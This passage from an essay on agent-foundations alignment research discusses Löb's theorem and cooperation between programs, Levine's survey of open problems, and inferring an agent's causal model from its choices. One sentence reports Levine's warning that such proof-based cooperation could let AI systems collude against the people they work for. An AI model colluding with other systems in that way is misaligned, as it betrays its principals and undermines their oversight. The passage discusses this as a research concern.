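Löb's theorem, which kept a parent program from trusting its child, lets two unrelated programs cooperate in this setting. But a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Levine asks how long a proof the two programs must be able to search for, and more generally how much longer the proof of $P$ can be than the proof of $\Box P \to P$. An answer would show roughly how much computing power cooperation requires, and not only that it is possible in principle.

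An AI system might well solve this soon, since other researchers have already automated such proofs for particular pairs of programs. It's less clear how much a solution would help, because today's AI agents don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs. Levine also points out that this kind of cooperation could let AI systems collude against the people they work for.

In another of the survey's problems, one closer to what an engineer would want, Levine asks how many tests it takes to work out an agent's causal model from its choices when those choices are partly random. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, and treatment A works only on the first and treatment B only on the second. You tell an AI how likely the first condition is, and vary that probability until its recommendation changes. If it switches from B to A at 40%, it must be treating $0.4 \times$ (A's success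 rate) as equal to $0.6 \times$ (B's success rate), so it acts as if A were one and a half times as effective. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that enough tests of this kind reveal the whole causal model behind an agent's choices, if the agent chooses almost perfectly and you know its goal. An answer to Levine's question would be useful, but the method requires knowing the goal, which is the main thing people would need to find out about a superintelligent system.

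Levine's collection complicates the claim that AI can't choose problems. While he was writing the survey, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems for it, in eight research agendas. Deciding whether these problems are good requires the kind of judgment that the models are said to lack, and Levine has asked readers for corrections.

alkjash argues that mathematicians are the right people to supply this judgment. If AI can do the calculations, what people can still add is taste in choosing questions and formalizing them, and "there's nobody with better taste than mathematicians". That is true of taste in mathematics, but a definition can be beautiful and still miss what matters about an AI system. The essay recommends agent foundations as one of the most mind-bending parts of alignment research. LessWrong rejected it automatically, under a rule against text written with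 AI.

In the fall of 2026, Aaronson taught a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin. The reading list in Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, includes MIRI's papers on corrigibility and functional decision theory, and the paper that introduced FairBot. A student presented each reading for discussion, as in a humanities seminar, because the field has no standard textbook or accepted body of mathematical theory to teach.
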